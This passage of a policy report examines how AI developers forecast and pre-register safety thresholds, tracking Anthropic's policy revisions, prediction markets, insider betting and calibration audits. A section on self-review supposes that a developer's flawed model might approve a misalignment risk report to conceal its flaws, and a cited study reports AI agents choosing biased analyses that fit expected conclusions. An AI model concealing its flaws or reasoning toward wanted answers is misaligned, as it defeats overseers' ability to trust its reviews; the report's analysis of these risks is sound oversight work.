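The closest thing to a public register in 2026 is Anthropic's list of dated safety goals, some with a stated confidence. The company also has private forecasts of how its future models will score, which METR couldn't describe because of the company's redactions. Anthropic relied on such expectations when it announced in November that it had met the automated-research threshold. As Zinner points out, the prospectus doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects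 from them, or when. Nobody will be able to score that forecast, but Anthropic could have made it checkable with one sentence, such as "We see a 70% chance that we will make two years of progress, at the old rate, between July 2026 and July 2027."

### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

A capability threshold is a kind of advance registration, because the developer decides, before a model exists, which results would call for which actions. Anthropic logs every change to its policy, so outsiders can follow its thresholds over time. The table leaves out changes that concern only reporting and review.

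| Date | Change | Effect | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | An autonomy threshold became a prompt for more testing; Anthropic added a threshold for AI research | Looser on autonomy, stricter on research | End of the policy's first year |
| 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split into two levels | More thresholds and more detail | Claude Opus 4 was less than two months from release |
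| 14 May 2025 | The required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | Eight days before Anthropic first applied that security standard |
| 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment and lower AI research threshold dropped; sabotage threshold added | Mostly looser | Two weeks after Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold |
| 2 April 2026 | "Doubling" defined as faster progress, not more productive researchers | Ruled out the easier reading | METR was reviewing the February risk report |
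| 26 May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold reworded | Looser in one way, stricter in another | Between the two risk reports |
| 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed | Harder to reach | A week before the date to which the August report applies |

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. The pause commitment was never absolute, because the first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund report that the second version extended this exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

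Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, or if every rival that has or will soon have one can make a strong case for its safety. In the critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that these conditions omit the most likely case, a close rival with worse safeguards.

A model had crossed the lower AI research threshold if it could replace an entry-level researcher, the same criterion used in the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the criterion to whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The new threshold was close to the old policy's higher one, so a model that could do a junior researcher's job but not double the pace of progress no longer crossed any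 research threshold.

In the July text, Anthropic illustrates a doubling with an example in which a year of normal progress brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company compares its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. For the threshold to be met, automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Alternatively, the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost.

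Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI. AI would then have doubled progress compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic's reason for not counting this is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't show.

The novel-weapons threshold became looser in one respect and stricter in another. In February it covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams build weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May it has covered only models that can take the place of scarce, world-leading specialists, and Mowshowitz worries that this condition overlooks other ways a model could help. The weapons now need only be as destructive as COVID-19.

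### Moving the goalposts or fixing bad rules?

Critics think Anthropic changes its thresholds when its models get close to them. Mowshowitz expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants changes to require much stronger justification when a decision is pending. He also objects to replacing fixed requirements with a "strong argument" that risk is low, because the company judges its own argument.

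Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, thinks the early rules were badly designed. He says they required protection against state-backed attackers that no company could provide in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, and that pausing alone would have let less careful rivals take the lead. He also thinks the rules rewarded the company for finding that its models were below the thresholds. He prefers goals a company can reach and a policy it can revise as it learns.

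Most of the changes since May 2025 loosened a rule or made an existing threshold harder to reach, and several came within days or weeks of a decision they could affect. That timing fits the critics' view, but it also largely fits Karnofsky's, because people find the flaws in a rule when they first try to apply it. He says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden response to Opus 4.6.

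The direction of the changes is more informative. If Anthropic were only correcting mistakes, some corrections should have made existing thresholds easier to cross. The only clear example is the change in the level of damage from novel weapons. But the April clarification is weak evidence for the critics, because the February text already referred to two years of "AI progress", which most readers would take to mean progress and not productivity.

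Anthropic has also accepted burdens that the critics would not have predicted. In May 2025 it applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. In November 2026 it declared that the automated-research threshold had been met. Karnofsky could cite this declaration as evidence that a company is more candid when a declaration doesn't force it to stop. A critic could reply that Anthropic admitted meeting the threshold only after removing the consequences. Both may be right. If so, registering a burdensome action in advance gives whoever judges the result a reason to get it wrong. A company can reduce this problem by giving the judgment to someone who won't bear the burden.

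Williams and Freund were most concerned about losing the pause commitment, but came to think that honesty about real constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is a good reason to change a promise, but it doesn't justify judging a model only by the new rule when the company already has evidence about that model. METR's estimate of the speed-up was 1.97 against a threshold of 2, so a baseline 2% lower would have put the company over the threshold. Anthropic could have reworded the threshold in July and still told readers in August how its models measured against both the February and July wordings. Readers would then have known whether the change affected the result, whatever the company's motive.

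The revised wording still hasn't settled whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR considered it only plausible that the company had done so by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings and the July text that it already had. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted report. If careful readers can disagree about whether similar evidence meets a threshold, the threshold needs a named judge and a written method of calculation.

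Anthropic's first policy was more specific about testing, and the company struggled to follow it. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the specified autonomy tasks without first updating the policy. It believed the new tasks were better and the risk was minimal. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below the thresholds. Tests go out of date quickly, but a company can deal with this by registering a new test for each model shortly before using it.

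### A registration sheet

The sheet below is for a hypothetical release test of the classifier in the running example. A company could complete it within a day.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | 1 March 2027, version 1. Testing runs from 5 to 9 April. |
| Question | Does the classifier block requests for help with making dangerous pathogens well enough for a public release? |
| Measure | The number of successful attacks out of 400 that its builders have not seen. An attack succeeds if the answer contains any item on a written list of dangerous steps. Unclear cases count as successes. |
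| Pass mark | No more than 4 successful attacks. |
| Independent forecast | 0–4 successes: 60%. 5–12: 30%. 13 or more: 10%. |
| Builders' forecast | 0–4 successes: 85%. 5–12: 13%. 13 or more: 2%. |
| Judge | Two outside graders, with a third if they disagree. None has a stake in the launch. |
| If 0–4 succeed | The classifier passes. The release still needs the other safety approvals. |
| If 5–12 succeed | No release. The builders may fix the classifier and take one retest with 400 new attacks. |
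| If 13 or more succeed | No release. The builders redesign the classifier, and the board receives the result within two days. |
| Amendments | The head of internal audit must approve any change and log the date, the reason, and who had seen which results. Changes made after testing starts apply only to the next test. |

The pass mark should come with an estimate of how often the test will be wrong. If the classifier misses 0.5% of attacks like these, it has about a 95% chance of passing. If it misses 2%, it has about a 10% chance. The sheet allows only one retest because, with five attempts, a classifier that misses 2% would have about a 41% chance of passing at least once.

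The company can learn from the two forecasts even if the classifier passes. If seven attacks succeed, the builders will have to explain why, since they gave only a 15% chance to more than four succeeding. Over many tests, the company can see whose forecasts deserve more weight.

### An acceptable amendment and a suspect one

On 22 March, before testing starts, an engineer notices that 25 of the 400 attacks also appear in the classifier's training data. The organiser replaces them with 25 new ones and keeps the pass mark the same. The head of internal audit approves the change and logs that nobody has seen any results. The change is acceptable because it fixes a clear fault and nobody could have known whether it would raise or lower the score.

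Seven attacks then succeed in the test. On 12 April the launch manager argues that four of them were unrealistic, since no amateur would write such prompts, and asks the company to exclude them. Excluding them would change the result to 3 out of 396, which would pass.

The manager may be right about those four. But nobody has examined the 393 attacks that failed, and many of them may be just as unrealistic. The company would have had no reason to look at the four if they had failed. Anthropic's selective follow-up on its Opus 4.6 survey had the same weakness. Under the sheet's rules, the result stays at 7 out of 400 and the release waits for a retest.

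To test the objection, the organiser can ask someone who doesn't know which attacks succeeded to judge all 400. If that person rejects 40, including one of the seven that succeeded, the result is 6 out of 360, or 1.7%, which is still worse than the pass mark of 1%. The company should publish both figures and use the reviewer's standard to choose attacks for the next test.

An amendment log is useful only if it keeps the old wording beside the new. US securities filings meet this requirement automatically, because a company that amends a prospectus can't withdraw the earlier version from the public record. Zinner could compare three versions of one paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it removed a statement that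 it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A reader with only the final version would not have seen how quickly the company's position changed.

### Registering without publishing

A developer can't publish its list of attacks without helping attackers, and it may not want rivals to see how good it expects its next model to be. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This may be a good reason for secrecy now, but not for preventing everyone from checking the forecasts later.

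The company can keep a document secret but publish its hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can work out the text from the hash. If the company publishes the hash on 1 March and shows an auditor the document in June, the auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the document since.

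Three precautions are necessary:

- **Add random characters to the file.** If the file contains only a forecast such as "60%", a rival can calculate the string for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.
- **Number the sheets and give an outsider the full list.** Otherwise the company could register one sheet that predicts a pass and another that predicts a failure, and later reveal only the one that came true.
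- **Set a date for opening each sheet.** A company that chooses the date itself can leave its embarrassing forecasts sealed.

A company that trusts an outside body enough can deposit the document there. The Open Science Framework, a registry for research plans, lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years. An evaluator such as METR could hold an AI developer's forecasts on similar terms and later publish only how many of the events given a 70% chance happened. Readers would learn how well calibrated the developer was without seeing the forecasts.

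## Prediction markets, outside forecasters and AI forecasters

A company that registers its forecasts still needs someone to make them. If it doesn't want to rely on whoever is responsible for the target, and has no separate forecasting team, it can let employees bet on the outcome, or ask outsiders or an AI model for a forecast.

### How trades become a probability

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose an AI developer gives its employees play money and lets them trade a share that pays 1 point if the classifier in the running example is ready by 1 June. If the share trades at 0.60, an engineer who thinks the chance is 35% expects to gain 0.25 points on every share she sells, so she sells, which lowers the price. A colleague who thinks the chance is 80% buys, which raises it. Managers read the price as a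 probability. The price only roughly matches the average opinion, because people who trade more have more influence on it.

In a small market there may be nobody to trade with. Many companies therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. In a common design by the economist Robin Hanson, the price of a yes-or-no share is

1 / (1 + e^(−n/b))

where n is the number of shares traders have bought minus the number they have sold, and b is a number that the organiser picks to make the price easier or harder to move. With b = 100, the price starts at 50%. Raising it to 80% takes 139 shares, which cost about 92 points.

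### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

The best evidence on company prediction markets comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of three large ones. One was at Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 invited employees, of whom 57 took part |
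| Main questions | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly car sales; which new features focus groups would like | Commodity prices, the economy, politics |
| Reward | $10,000 of raffle prizes a quarter | A raffle for several $100 vouchers | Publicity for the best traders |
| Bias | Optimistic at first | Optimistic about features | Almost none |

Ford's market had the hardest competition, because the company plans production around its experts' sales forecasts. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', so its typical error was about 13% smaller. The comparison covered only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and the p-value was 0.104. If the market and the experts were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The markets at Google and Koch also beat those companies' experts, but the experts were only choosing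 the ranges for the questions and may not have tried as hard.

Google's market is the most relevant to an AI developer because employees were betting on their own company's targets. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same market, looked at questions with two possible answers, one of them better for Google. Traders priced the better outcome at 46% on average, but it happened only about 20% of the time (counting each trade equally). Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet 65% of the time. The traders may therefore have expected less success than the guideline implied, but they were still far too optimistic.

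The optimism came from questions about whether projects would finish on schedule. It was not statistically significant on questions about product quality and demand, and traders tended to be pessimistic about outside events. Koch asked only about outside events, and its market had almost no bias. So a market doesn't necessarily remove wishful thinking about a company's own deadlines, which is the bias an AI developer would most want to remove.

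Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, and they tended to bet that the project would succeed. New hires were also optimistic. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they hadn't yet learned how far Google's deadlines and demand forecasts were goals rather than predictions.

Traders were also more optimistic when Google's shares rose. A 2% rise was associated with prediction market prices 3 to 4 percentage points higher for outcomes good for the company, and the effect disappeared within two days. This looks more like a passing mood than manipulation, because a manager who wants to impress her boss has the same reason to manipulate prices when the shares fall.

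The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the period, in 2007. Traders with good records bet against it, and traders who did badly were more likely to stop trading. Optimism in an AI developer's market might fade in the same way, but two years is a long time in AI, and a company that is hiring quickly will keep adding inexperienced traders.

### Why good forecasts went unused

Google's managers got at least one useful warning from the company's first prediction market. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. One executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans for the new team and made the hire that quarter.

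This seems to have been unusual. Google started a second market in 2020, and Google Cloud reports that more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions. Its creator, Dan Schwarz, writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) that it was hard to turn these predictions into anything decision-makers could use. Part of the problem was that any employee could write a question, which usually went badly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. In a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion of the article, Schwarz also recalls that employees asked when Google would add language models to Gmail, while executives would rather have known when Microsoft would add them to Outlook.

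Schwarz concludes that forecasts about competitors are much easier to use than forecasts about internal progress. Acting on the latter means dealing with the "moral mazes" he says managers face, because somebody has to admit that a project is late, and somebody may lose staff over it. This is discouraging for this report's purpose, since a separated forecast is mostly for predicting internal progress. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) is also discouraging. Its most confident conclusion is that company prediction markets fail to catch on.

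The company should therefore decide how it will act on the price before it opens the market. For example, the head of sales could agree in January that if the classifier's price is below 40% on 1 March, her staff will stop promising customers a June release. If no manager will agree to anything like this, the market probably isn't worth running.

### Hazards of an internal market

A prediction market needs many traders who know different things. In Google's internal market, only 1,463 of the 6,425 employees with accounts ever traded, and Cowgill and colleagues found that people who shared an office tended to hold similar positions. Ten traders from one safety team may therefore add little more information than two or three. If only 15 people are allowed to know about a project, collecting their probability estimates anonymously is simpler than running a market and probably as good.

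People also have a reason to manipulate a price that managers watch. Suppose the manager in charge of the classifier wants the board to see 80% when the true chance is 35%. With the market maker described above, she spends 92 points on 139 shares that are worth about 49 points on average, so she expects to lose 43. A colleague who knows the true chance can expect to gain about 48 points by selling until the price falls to 35%. Other traders can therefore profit by correcting a manipulated price, provided that they know the truth, are allowed to trade and care about the points. Google's prizes came to between $25 and $100 per active trader each quarter, far less than a promotion is worth.

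Schwarz, replying to critics in the Hacker News thread, said that people who have studied company markets haven't found manipulation. That is slightly too reassuring, since Cowgill and Zitzewitz think strategic betting may explain some of the optimism in Google's markets. A company may lose little information by barring a project's team from the market on that project, because the team members and their friends made no consistent profit from what they knew. But the team may include the one engineer who has doubts, so the company should still ask team members for anonymous estimates.

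When managers act on a market's price, they can make its forecast wrong. The Google employees who bet against the executive hire had judged the old plan correctly but lost their last bet because management changed the plan. If this happens often, well-informed people will stop betting on anything that managers can fix. The organiser can settle such bets at the price just before the change, or word the question so that it assumes the current plan ("with the present team and budget").

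Nearly every trader in an internal market owns shares in the company and so has a reason to hope for good news, which play money does nothing to offset. At a listed company, the internal market's price may also be inside information. Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced a delay in training, so anyone who had seen an internal market on that delay could have used it to trade the shares. Restricting who sees the price reduces this risk but leaves fewer traders. Google kept its market open to everyone and left out its most sensitive projects, which is one reason the market covered only a little over 60% of the company's quarterly goals.

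Even play money can tempt people to use confidential information. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* describes a signatory of the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI who had heard when it would come out. She stayed up until 2 a.m. refreshing the page and bet as soon as the statement appeared.

### Staff who bet on public markets

Betting with real money increases the incentive to misuse company information. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, a large public betting site. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading in June, alleging that he had used company data to win his bets.

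ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes how betting sites have been trying to curb insider trading. But Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that he didn't expect Polymarket to adopt financial markets' usual insider-trading rules soon. An AI developer therefore needs its own rule. A ban on betting with confidential information is too narrow, because a tester who has bet on a delayed launch can cause the delay by asking for another week of tests. It is safer to forbid staff from betting on anything the company does or influences.

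The rule should also cover outside reviewers. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case in which the accused worked for the auditor. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model could make the same kind of bet.

### How well outsiders have predicted AI

Epoch AI, working with two other groups, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of them had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less.

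| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
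| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest errors were in forecasts about the world outside the benchmarks, and some of these were too high and others too low. These forecasters were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they still underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half.

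The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. One result doesn't prove that 30% was wrong, but the forecasters' written reasons suggest a mistake, because many of them doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Some also expected developers to avoid reporting dangerous abilities. Epoch thinks this expectation contributed to the low forecasts for both Cybench and weapons risk, which suggests that forecasters can adjust too much for a company's incentives.

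Forecasters with excellent general records have done worse on questions about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on other questions) when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. A company that hires outside forecasters should therefore choose them for their record on questions about AI.

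Public betting markets are a poor substitute so far. In *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (Asterisk, 2026), Schwarz counts only dozens of markets on AI and finds their quality too low to guide a decision. In some, people bet on which model will be best this week, as determined by a ranking based on users' votes.

Outsiders also work from old information. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' revenue rate, using OpenAI's number from August 2024. Epoch estimates that the rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the newer figure, as the boldest of the typical forecasts would have done, gives $19.2 billion, still far below the result, so stale data explains only a small part of that error. Old information is a bigger problem for questions about an unreleased model, where an outsider may have no data at all.

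A company can use outside forecasters without showing them confidential results by splitting the question in two. The outsiders forecast something public, such as when any model will reach 90% on a cybersecurity benchmark. The company's own forecasters, who can see the private results, estimate how far its models are ahead of the public ones. The company can then check each estimate separately.

Outsiders also have a stake in what they forecast. Three-quarters of the people in Epoch's survey saw a more than 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction, and those who have said so publicly have a reason to defend that view. A company should ask outsiders to declare their bets, shares and public positions.

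### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI models' forecasts with people's on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model. The institute extended the trend and projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend has held, the best models are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

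That comparison covers general questions, many of them about economics and world events. It doesn't show that a model can predict whether a particular team will finish a classifier by June. A developer can test this by giving the model the plans and early test results of 50 finished projects, with the outcomes removed, and scoring its predictions. The model must not have seen the outcomes in its training data, which is a real risk if the company trains on its own documents.

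AI models make blind forecasts easier. Staff who have heard the target date can't forget it, but a company can give one copy of a model the evidence alone and another copy the evidence and the date, then compare their forecasts. This works only if the model didn't learn the date in training.

An AI model's analysis can still be biased towards a particular conclusion. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, August 2026) gave four AI agents identical data under different labels. In one task, the agents analysed 20,000 invented medical records to decide whether an exposure, labelled as alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others, caused throat cancer. The exposure was harmful in both cases, but wrongly adjusting for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure could hide the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis with this flaw in 6% of the alcohol runs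 and 66% of the vaccine runs.

This could be ordinary use of background knowledge, since there are good reasons to doubt that vaccines cause cancer. Yang therefore made a second set of data, in which the exposure was harmless and the same flawed adjustment made it look harmful. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 chose the flawed analysis in 12% and 20% of the alcohol runs, respectively, and in none of the vaccine runs. They seemed to accept the method when it gave the expected answer. Claude Opus 4.8 never chose it this time, and GPT-5.6 Sol avoided it with both sets of data. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", which seems right.

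The study concerns models' existing beliefs rather than their desires, so it doesn't test desirability bias, but such beliefs could do similar damage to a forecast. A model that has read thousands of pages describing its developer as careful may judge that developer's safety evidence more favorably. Clear instructions help somewhat. Explaining to GLM-5.2 what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure cut the gap between its alcohol and vaccine conclusions from 88 to 54 percentage points. A company can check for the problem by submitting the same risk report twice, once under its own name and once under a rival's.

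### Can a developer's own model be independent?

Claude reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In some ways a model is a better reviewer than an employee, because it owns no shares, earns no launch bonus, and can read all of a long report overnight. The company can also show it confidential material without sending that material outside the company.

But Anthropic trained Claude, whereas an employee has a career and a conscience that the company didn't design. Whoever runs such a review chooses the instructions, the documents and possibly which of several attempts to keep. The model may also make the same mistakes as employees who used it to write or check the report.

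The problem is worst when the report is about misalignment. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer's models have a serious flaw that would lead them to conceal it. A sound model approves the report 90% of the time, and a flawed one does the same to avoid suspicion. After an approval, the chance of a flaw is still 5%, so the review provides no evidence about whether the models are flawed.

Criticism from the same model can still be useful because a person can check it. If Claude points out that a table contradicts the summary, anyone can look at the table. A company should use its own model to find errors but give the model's approval almost no weight. It can test the model by planting ten mistakes in a draft and counting how many it finds. The company should also publish the instructions it gave the model and every attempt, and get a review from at least one other developer's model.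 That review isn't fully independent, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text, but the other developer has no reason to train its model to flatter a rival.

No single source of forecasts suits every question, and all of them are weak for the rarest events. In a prediction market, for example, people have no financial reason to bet on a catastrophe they don't expect to survive.

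| Question | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Will a large internal project finish on time? | An internal market that excludes the project's team | Optimism about deadlines; managers who ignore the price |
| Will a secret project finish on time? | Anonymous probabilities from the few people who know about it | People guessing who gave which answer |
| What will competitors or regulators do? | An internal market, alongside outside forecasters | Leaks, and staff who bet on public markets |
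| When will AI reach a public benchmark score? | Outsiders with a good record on AI, and AI forecasters | Forecasts that are too low; scores that don't reflect real-world effects |
| Is an unreleased model safe enough to release? | Outside reviewers with full access | Too little time; reviewers who want another invitation |
| Does a risk report contain errors? | Models from several developers, with people checking what they find | Treating a model's approval as evidence of safety |
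| How likely is a catastrophe? | Several outside panels that publish their reasons | No track record to check, and shared blind spots |

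## Checking whether the separation works

A company can appoint independent forecasters, hide the target from them and register every question, and still get forecasts that lean towards what management wants. To detect this bias, it has to compare the forecasts with what happened and with each other.

### Scoring a batch of forecasts

An audit needs two numbers. For each forecast, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over n forecasts:

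Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

Average signed error = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)

The Brier score measures accuracy by averaging the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so the score can't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The average signed error (forecast minus outcome) can, and a positive value means that events happened less often than the forecaster expected.

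Suppose a safety team gives each of 20 milestones an 80% chance. It should expect 16 to happen, but only 11 do. Each success adds a squared error of 0.04 and each failure adds 0.64, so the Brier score is (11 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.64)/20, or 0.31. The team would have done better by answering 50% every time. Its signed error is 0.80 − 0.55, or 25 percentage points too high. If each milestone really had an 80% chance, the team would do this badly only about 1% of the time.

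Three successes out of five is a similar success rate (60%), but a calibrated team would do that badly about 26% of the time. Anthropic's public list of safety goals is closer to this case, since only six goals had passed their first target date by October 2026.

Even 20 forecasts are not many. Suppose the company investigates whenever 12 or fewer of the 20 happen. If the team's "80%" is accurate, there is about a 3% chance of a false alarm. If it really means 60%, the company will still miss the problem about four times in ten. The calculation also assumes that the milestones are independent. If one late chip delivery caused all nine failures, they are closer to a single failure than to nine independent ones, and the 1% figure is far too small.

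### Who scores, and what goes unscored

Few organisations have published an audit like this. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined forecasts by staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants. The average Brier score was 0.217. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, except that events given a probability above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, though only eight scored forecasts were that confident.

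Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 743 had been scored true or false. The other 45% were overdue or marked "not assessed". The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and Prieto warns that people may have judged ambiguous cases in their own favour.

Missing verdicts could distort the results more at an AI developer, where an abandoned project's milestones may never be scored. Suppose the team in the example scores only 15 of its 20 milestones, including all 11 successes. Its success rate then appears to be 73%, which is not unusual for forecasts of 80%. An auditor should therefore also calculate the success rate with every overdue forecast counted as a failure.

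### Finding out whether desire is the cause

A signed error of 25 points is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show why the team was overconfident. The team may have been too hopeful, had little experience of such projects, lost staff halfway through, or told management a number it didn't believe.

The pattern of errors can help distinguish wishful thinking from ordinary overconfidence. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports on 198 resolved forecasts by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Events its researchers considered likely happened a little less often than they expected, while events they considered unlikely happened a little more often. For example, events given an average probability of 17% happened 25% of the time. If most of these events were ones the researchers wanted, wishful thinking should have made the low forecasts too high as well. Probabilities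 that are too extreme at both ends look more like ordinary overconfidence. However, GiveWell also found that it was often optimistic about timelines.

Three comparisons can test for desire more directly.

If desire is biasing forecasts, people should overestimate the chance of outcomes they want and underestimate the chance of outcomes they don't. A test of this needs an unwanted outcome that isn't just the opposite of the wanted one, because an engineer who underestimates the work from inexperience will overestimate the chance of "ready by June" and underestimate the chance of "late" without any wishful thinking.

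Contests that only one side can win avoid this problem. Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015), in *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, asked 1,116 American football fans how many games the teams they liked most and least would win next season. Wins had to average 8 across all teams, but fans predicted 9.59 for the teams they liked and 6.10 for those they disliked, so their bias was detectable before the season began. A year earlier, 32 reporters who each covered one team had predicted an average of 8.93 wins for their teams. That result should concern a company whose forecasters sit with the teams they assess.

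An AI developer could copy this when four teams are building rival classifiers. If each team gives its own classifier a 40% chance of stopping the most attacks, the probabilities add up to 160% instead of 100%, so the teams are too optimistic by 15 points on average. Wanting to win may not be the only reason, because people also know the strengths of their own work better than those of others' work.

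The company can compare how target owners and non-owners answer the same questions. Simmons and Massey did this with football fans in *Is optimism real?* and found that a team's supporters were much more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win.

At a company, the owners may be more hopeful because they know more, so the company has to compare both groups' forecasts with the results. Suppose the owners gave each of the 20 milestones an 80% chance, the non-owners gave each 60%, and 11 succeeded. That result is about 22 times as likely if the true chance was 60% as if it was 80%. This would be strong evidence that the owners' extra optimism was unwarranted, but they might just be more optimistic people. The company can test this by having the owners of two projects forecast both. If each group is too hopeful only about its own project, temperament can't explain the difference.

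A developer can also ask forecasters how much they want each outcome. Massey and colleagues asked this of a random half of the football fans in their study, always after the fans had made their predictions, in case asking changed their answers, which it didn't. Fans whose desire for a win was one standard deviation stronger were about 5 percentage points more likely to predict one, after controls for team quality.

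**Showing or hiding the target at random** is the best of the three comparisons, because the two groups should then be similar in knowledge and temperament. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) reports results from the experiment with 46 outsourcing companies described earlier. For one project, some companies read that the client expected the system within three weeks. Their median estimate was 142 hours of work, compared with 214 for companies that had not read this. The companies could not win a contract by guessing low, because the researchers had told them they would not build the system. For another project, companies that read about the client's very low budget gave a median estimate of 724 hours, compared with 956 for the rest.

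Random assignment shows that the deadline lowered the estimates, but it doesn't show that wishful thinking was the reason. The companies may have anchored on the three weeks, which is about 120 working hours for one person. In another of Jørgensen's experiments, software professionals estimated 456 hours on average with no hint from the customer, 99 after hearing that the customer expected 50, and 555 after hearing 1,000. Wishful thinking can't easily explain why a high number raised the estimate. A company can separate the two effects by showing a third group an arbitrary date that nobody wants. If the real target shifts forecasts no more than the arbitrary date does, anchoring is the more likely cause.

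The table shows what each comparison could detect with 40 forecasts. "Usually" means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The figures assume that two people's forecasts of the same event typically differ by 20 to 30 points.

| Comparison | Smallest gap it would usually detect | What else could explain a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 20 wanted and 20 unwanted outcomes | About 40 points | One set of questions was harder |
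| An owner and a non-owner on the same 20 questions | About 20 points | Owners know more, or are more optimistic people |
| Target shown to one of two forecasters, at random, on the same 20 questions | About 20 points | Anchoring, or a wish to please management |

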